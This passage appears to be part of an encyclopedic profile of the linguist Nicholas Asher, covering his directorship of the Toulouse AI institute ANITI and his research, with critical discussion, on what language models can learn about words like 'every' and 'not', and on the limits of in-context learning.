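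Asher and Hunter say this can happen to a rational person, which seems too generous. They say that the bias can grow stronger even when a site only repeats itself. A careful Bayesian would give no weight to a repetition that was certain whether or not the site was reliable, so the calculation only works if the reader counts the same evidence repeatedly. The proof about the game also assumes that readers never accept a proposal while they have any argument against it, however poor. Asher and Hunter call this assumption the weak link, and suggest that a reader should be wary of attacks from a source with an interest in being believed. Their result is more convincing as a description of how people stay biased than as a proof that good reasoning can't correct the bias.

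### ANITI

Asher began his term as the first scientific director of ANITI, the Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute, in 2019. ANITI has sister institutes in Grenoble, Nice and Paris, and the French government gave all four a renewable initial term of four years, according to ANITI's *Artificial and Natural Intelligence Toulouse Institute*.

ANITI was to specialise in hybrid AI, which combines learning from data with explicit models that can express constraints and support logical reasoning. Université de Toulouse's *ANITI* gives a practical reason for this. Toulouse builds aircraft, and the authorities that certify them want strong guarantees, which are hard to give for a system that has only learned from examples. The institute's three programmes covered certifying autonomous systems; fair data and public acceptance; and assistants for design and industry. Asher's parsers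 had already combined the two approaches on a small scale, using SDRT's constraints to choose among connections that a program had learned to predict.

ANITI was far larger than anything he had run before. It lists about 200 researchers, 24 research chairs, more than 50 partners and a budget of 100 million euros from academic, industrial and government sources. The original plans included more than 30 chairs and around 100 start-ups by 2023.

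Other people did most of that research. Asher's own papers as director include work with Paul and Chris Russell on what makes an explanation of an algorithm's decision fair and adequate, and a study of gender bias in programs that recommend jobs, with his doctoral student Fanny Jourdan and others. He also continued his research on dialogue and won grants with LINAGORA and Airbus, among others.

Serge Gratton, a professor of applied mathematics at INP Toulouse, succeeded Asher on 1 April 2023 to lead the institute's next scientific programme. ANITI announced that Asher would continue to work there as an emeritus research director. Since then he has worked mostly on language models. In 2025 Thompson, Chaturvedi and Asher tested whether information about discourse structure helps a model follow corrections while moving blocks. In 2026 Asher and Hunter released EIFFEL, a benchmark of French idioms.

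ANITI has grown into what ActuIA, a French trade publication, calls a full-fledged cluster, with more partners and longer-term funding. The government approved the plan in May 2024, and the cluster officially launched on 7 July 2025, more than two years after Asher stepped down. It aims to double the number of master's students it trains, from 500 a year.

In 2019, Asher received the CNRS silver medal and the science prize of the Académie d'Occitanie, a regional learned society. The CNRS Images caption for his medal portrait lists his specialities as natural language processing, reasoning and the formal modelling of semantics and pragmatics. It doesn't mention ANITI, which had only just opened.

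## What does he say language models cannot learn, and does the argument hold?

In *Limits for learning with Language Models* (2023), Asher, Swarnadeep Bhar, Akshay Chaturvedi, Julie Hunter and Soumya Paul argue that a language model can't fully learn what "every" means, no matter how large it is or how much text it learns from.

The claim covers much more than the word "every". "Always" means at every time, and "necessarily" means in every possible circumstance. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every circumstance where the first is true. A model that couldn't learn what "every" means therefore couldn't learn entailment, and it would lack semantic competence by the standard Asher has held since his dissertation.

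### Everything is blue

Language models assign probabilities to continuations, the longer strings that begin with a given string. Asher and colleagues use this to apply truth conditions to language models. They represent each circumstance as a string that describes it, and the meaning of a sentence as the set of strings describing circumstances in which it is true.

Their main example is "Every object is blue". They describe a world with a list, such as "object 1 is blue, object 2 is not blue". "Every" sets no limit on the number of objects, so the list may go on forever. The sentence corresponds to the set of infinite lists in which "not blue" never occurs. One "not blue" excludes a list from this set for good, but no finite part of a list is enough to establish that the list belongs, because even after a million blue objects the next might be red.

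The Borel hierarchy makes this more precise. Its lowest level contains sets like "the third object is blue", where some finite part of the list always settles whether the condition holds. "Every object is blue" and "some object is blue" are one level up because they join infinitely many such conditions, the first with "and" and the second with "or". Asher had placed the coherence of a conversation higher still in his work on message exchange games.

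The paper's central theorem is that a language model can learn some sets at the lowest level and none above it. To "effectively learn" the meaning of "every", a model needs a threshold that separates the right lists from the wrong ones. After a finite amount of training, the probability that it gives a list, on the hypothesis that everything is blue, must be above the threshold if the list fits the sentence and below it if not. The main proof then goes roughly as follows:

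1. A model calculates the probability of a long string by multiplying the probabilities of its parts.
2. Suppose that it gives each "is blue" a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole list is 0.53 after six objects and 0.48 after seven.
3. If the threshold is 0.5, the seventh object takes the list below it, although everything on the list is blue.
4. A lower threshold only delays the failure. With a threshold of 0.1, it comes at the 22nd object.
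5. No threshold works for lists of every length, so the model hasn't effectively learned "every".

A second proof assumes that the model starts with no bias toward any hypothesis. If its training lists have at most ten objects, they fit "every object is blue" and "the first ten objects are blue" equally well, so there is no basis for favoring the first hypothesis over the second.

Asher and colleagues conclude that every model becomes unreliable beyond some length, even for finite lists. They accept that models may learn many nouns, verbs and adjectives well enough from finite samples and can succeed at tasks like translation and summarization.

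### Would the proof rule out people too?

The objections that follow don't come from a published reply. The first is that the probability of a list is different from a judgement about it. A fair coin has less than a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, but anyone who sees this happen can say that every toss was heads. Similarly, a model might give a very low probability to a text that lists a hundred blue objects, and still answer "yes" when asked whether everything on the list is blue. The answer is a single word, and its probability can be close to 1 however long the list is. Effective learning is defined in terms of the probability of the list, but understanding "every" seems to mean giving the right answer.

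The main proof also has a smaller gap. A probability can keep falling without passing a given threshold. If the model gives the first object a probability of 0.9, the second 0.99, the third 0.999 and so on, the product never goes below 0.89. This gap can probably be closed for real models, because the probability they can give any next word usually has a fixed limit slightly below 1, but the first objection would remain.

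The second proof seems to rule out human learners too. No child has met an infinite collection. A child who hears "every" used about a few toys, and who gives equal weight to all the hypotheses that fit, has no more reason than the model to prefer "every" to "the first ten". Children presumably learn the word because they favor some hypotheses over others. In a footnote, Asher and colleagues distinguish their result from the old problem of induction, that past cases never guarantee future ones, on the grounds that their result uses particular features of language models and gives a finite bound. But the second proof relies mainly on the assumption that the learner has no preferences, and under that assumption people couldn't learn the word either.

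They come close to conceding this in their list of limitations. They don't know how their claims would fare under different assumptions about learning. They also haven't considered ways of restricting the hypotheses, such as the constraints linguists have proposed on the possible meanings of words like "every".

Asher's argument has a precedent in linguistics, a 1967 result by E. Mark Gold that Cheng and Cotterell (2026) recall in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*. Gold showed that a learner who hears only grammatical sentences, and never finds out which strings are ungrammatical, can't in general be sure of arriving at the right grammar. Children learn to talk anyway, so Gold's assumptions can't describe their situation. Asher's theorem should probably be read the same way. It shows that a learner with no useful preferences can't learn "every", but leaves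 open which preferences a trained network has.

Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reject the idea that models trained on strings can't in principle be linguistically competent. They are answering other critics, who infer that a system trained on strings can represent only strings. Asher's argument is more careful. He accepts that a network can represent the meaning of "every" to any degree of precision and denies only that it can learn that meaning. But he disagrees with Mahowald about competence. The 2023 paper criticizes an earlier article by Mahowald and others for separating skill with language from skill at reasoning, which Asher thinks belong together.

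### From two objects to long lists

The tests in the 2023 paper are now mainly of historical interest. Asher and colleagues gave BERT-large, an early language model, short descriptions like "The car is blue. The house is red" and asked whether everything was blue. It got all five true cases right and all five false ones wrong. RoBERTa-large, a stronger related model, got all nine true cases right but identified only 4 of the 53 false ones, and those four had at most four objects each. A model that nearly always answers "yes" would get the same results, so they provide little evidence about a limit on length.

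The trials of ChatGPT in January 2023 were more interesting but less systematic. One prompt described a shirt with blue bears, snails, guitars, rabbits and stars. It also mentioned fifteen hearts without giving their color. ChatGPT said that everything on the shirt was blue. The researchers called these trials anecdotal because the answers changed from day to day.

Even small models now do much better. Nakshbandi, An and colleagues (2026), in *Neither True nor False*, tested seven models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. If three of five hearts on a card are red, "All the hearts are red" is false and "Not all the hearts are red" is true. The models were right about such sentences at least 96% of the time. The task was easier than Asher's because the models were told how many hearts were red and didn't have to go through a list.

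The models had far more trouble with "the". Most adults say that "The hearts are red" is neither true nor false of this card, and say the same of "The hearts aren't red". No model recognized this for both sentences in more than 15% of cases. The Borel hierarchy doesn't predict that "the" should be harder than "all".

Results for other words on Asher's list are mixed. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), 29 models had accuracies from 20.2% to 81.8%. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) tested models that process images as well as text, and the hardest words for them were "many" and "some". The leading models of 2025 did better on written logic problems, with Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 coming close to a perfect score in *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025).

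Models still had trouble with length in *SortBench* (2025). They sorted short lists fairly well, but their scores fell as the lists grew towards 256 items. This fits Asher's prediction that each model has a limit, though a gradual decline looks more like accumulated mistakes than a missing concept.

### Strong hallucinations

In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) turned from the word "every" to the word "not". A strong hallucination is logically incoherent, so it can't be true in any circumstance, whereas an ordinary one, such as a wrong date of birth, is false but could have been true. For example, they told Meta's Llama 2 to report an entailment if, given a premise, a hypothesis could be true and could not be false. The model correctly answered that both conditions held, but then reported that there was no entailment.

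Asher and Bhar argue that such errors are inevitable. If we think there is a 30% chance of rain, we should think there is a 70% chance of no rain, because the two must add up to 100%. But a language model divides its probability among all possible strings. "It will rain" and "It won't rain" each get a small share, and the rest goes to everything else someone might say. Logical truths raise a similar problem. Each should have a probability of 1, but there are infinitely many, and a model's probabilities add up to only 1.

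The trouble with this proof is that the probability of saying a sentence isn't a degree of belief in it. (This objection, too, doesn't come from a published reply.) Most of us are certain that seven is greater than three, but we hardly ever say so. To find out whether a model treats a sentence as true, we could ask it and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no", which can add up to nearly 1. One of Asher and Bhar's own experiments supports this. After training on question answering, the larger models they tested made no mistakes on simple yes-or-no questions about sentences containing "no". Asher and Bhar suggest that the models succeeded because they had only two answers to choose between.

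Asher and Bhar propose handling "not" with a separate rule instead of treating it as another word. The model estimates the probability of the positive sentence, and the rule subtracts it from 1. Suppose the model completes "The capital of France is" with Paris at 0.8, Toulouse at 0.15 and Marseille at 0.05. For "The capital of France is not", the rule gives Paris 0.2, Toulouse 0.85 and Marseille 0.95. These add up to 2, so they can't be the probabilities of competing next words. Asher and Bhar instead treat each number as a measure of how assertible its sentence is. These measures need not add up to 1, because several negative sentences can be true together.

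Without the rule, RoBERTa-large gave the same completion to a sentence and its negation in 32 of 51 cases. With it, this never happened, but that was almost guaranteed because the rule reverses the model's ranking. The tests of entailment are more informative. Llama 2's accuracy on examples with negation rose from 71% to 80% on one dataset and from 43% to 72% on another. A version with extra training on positive examples went from 46% to 73%. To get these gains, the researchers had to mark which part of a sentence "not" applied to. In "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping", for example, it applies to "sleeping" rather than "with blue shoes".

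### Long proofs

Asher and Bhar also claim that a model which produces ever longer chains of reasoning will eventually make a logical error. This is plausible if the model makes mistakes at a steady rate and never corrects them. With 99.9% reliability at each step, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without an error is about 37%, and for 10,000 steps it is less than one in 20,000. But their proof relies on the falling probability of the whole chain, which can become very low even if the correct next step is always the most likely one. In that case, a model that always chose the most likely step would make no mistakes.

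In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's language model, Claude, according to Understanding AI (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

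The Riemann hypothesis is a claim about every member of an infinite set, the "nontrivial zeros" of a certain function. A single zero in the wrong place would refute it, but checking zeros one by one could never confirm it, as with the blue objects. A finite proof could establish it because rules of inference let us reason about all the cases at once. Asher says this kind of reasoning is part of the meaning of "every", so by his own standard the proof would be good evidence of competence with the word.

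It doesn't directly refute the claim about long chains, which concerns a model working alone. Lean rejects invalid steps, so errors need not reach the finished proof. Combining a learned model with a logical checker is close to the hybrid AI that Asher favored at ANITI.

### Straight lines and large numbers

Asher, Omar Naim and others in Toulouse have since studied in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. If the examples pair 1 with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, we can work out that 4 pairs with 9, because the points lie on a straight line.

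Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, trained more than 30 small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, on this task alone. The models were almost perfect on lines like those in training, but not on steeper or higher ones. When the lines varied ten times as much as in training, one of the largest models had an average squared error of 73.5, while averaging the three nearest known points gave an error of 4. The models' predictions never went beyond "boundary values", which seemed to depend on the largest and smallest values in training. A wider range of training examples moved the boundaries outwards but made the models less precise.

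Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, extended the work to curves and looked for causes of the models' errors. Even for straight lines, the error rose from 0.000009 to 27 when the range of slopes and heights grew tenfold, while the standard statistical method stayed exact. One cause is a rescaling step just before the output, which caps predictions. Another is attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight a transformer gives each part of its prompt. On unfamiliar inputs, attention sometimes concentrated on the equivalent of fewer than two positions. Models trained without the rescaling step still failed, and so did models with less concentrated attention, so neither cause explains the whole failure.

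Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025), in *SSA*, returned to the word "every". They trained small transformers to classify whether every number in a sequence was positive, using sequences of up to 40 numbers. The models also did well on much longer sequences if the numbers were of the usual size. This counts somewhat against the 2023 paper, where length was the obstacle. The small models' errors came from unusually large numbers. If a sequence contained 70 among mostly tiny numbers, the model attended almost entirely to the 70 and classified the whole sequence as positive. Two larger Llama models, however, failed on longer sequences, as the 2023 paper would predict.

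The researchers blame softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. It uses exponentials, so it exaggerates differences. If two items have scores of 1 and 5, the second gets 98% of the weight. If both scores are ten times larger, the first item gets practically nothing. Their replacement, Scaled Signed Averaging or SSA, turns a score x into

(1 + b|x|)^(sgn(x)·n)

where sgn(x) is 1 for positive scores and −1 for negative ones, and training can adjust b and n. With b = 1 and n = 2, scores of 1 and 5 give the first item 10% of the weight, and scores of 10 and 50 still leave it with 4%.

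SSA made fewer errors with "every" on long sequences and large numbers. Naim and colleagues also trained two language models of 114 million parameters on the same text. The SSA model predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 19.7 against 21.9 (lower is better), and scored higher on all eleven benchmarks. Some of those gains are hard to interpret because the softmax model did so badly, getting 38% on a set of yes-or-no questions where guessing would get about 50%. In a third experiment, with a model trained on speech to children, one version of SSA raised the score on a test of quantifiers from 71% to 84% and another lowered it to 65%. The paper appeared at the main computational linguistics conference in 2026, but the method still needs to be tested on a large model.

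### Every screw in the door

The practical concern in these papers is reliability. Asher and colleagues imagine telling a robot to tighten every screw of a door, never to walk on an airplane wing, or to stop drilling immediately if certain conditions hold. Getting such instructions mostly right isn't good enough if lives are at stake. They warn in their ethics statement that we can't fully trust language models with tasks that need accurate reasoning. Naim and colleagues advise caution about using in-context learning in place of retraining, since real-world conditions may differ from those in training.

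A door has a finite number of screws, though, and the 2023 proof doesn't establish how long a list any particular model can handle, so an engineer would have to test that. The robot also might not need to rely on the model for the whole job. A simple program could keep a list of the screws, tick off each one as the robot tightens it, and keep the robot working until none are left.
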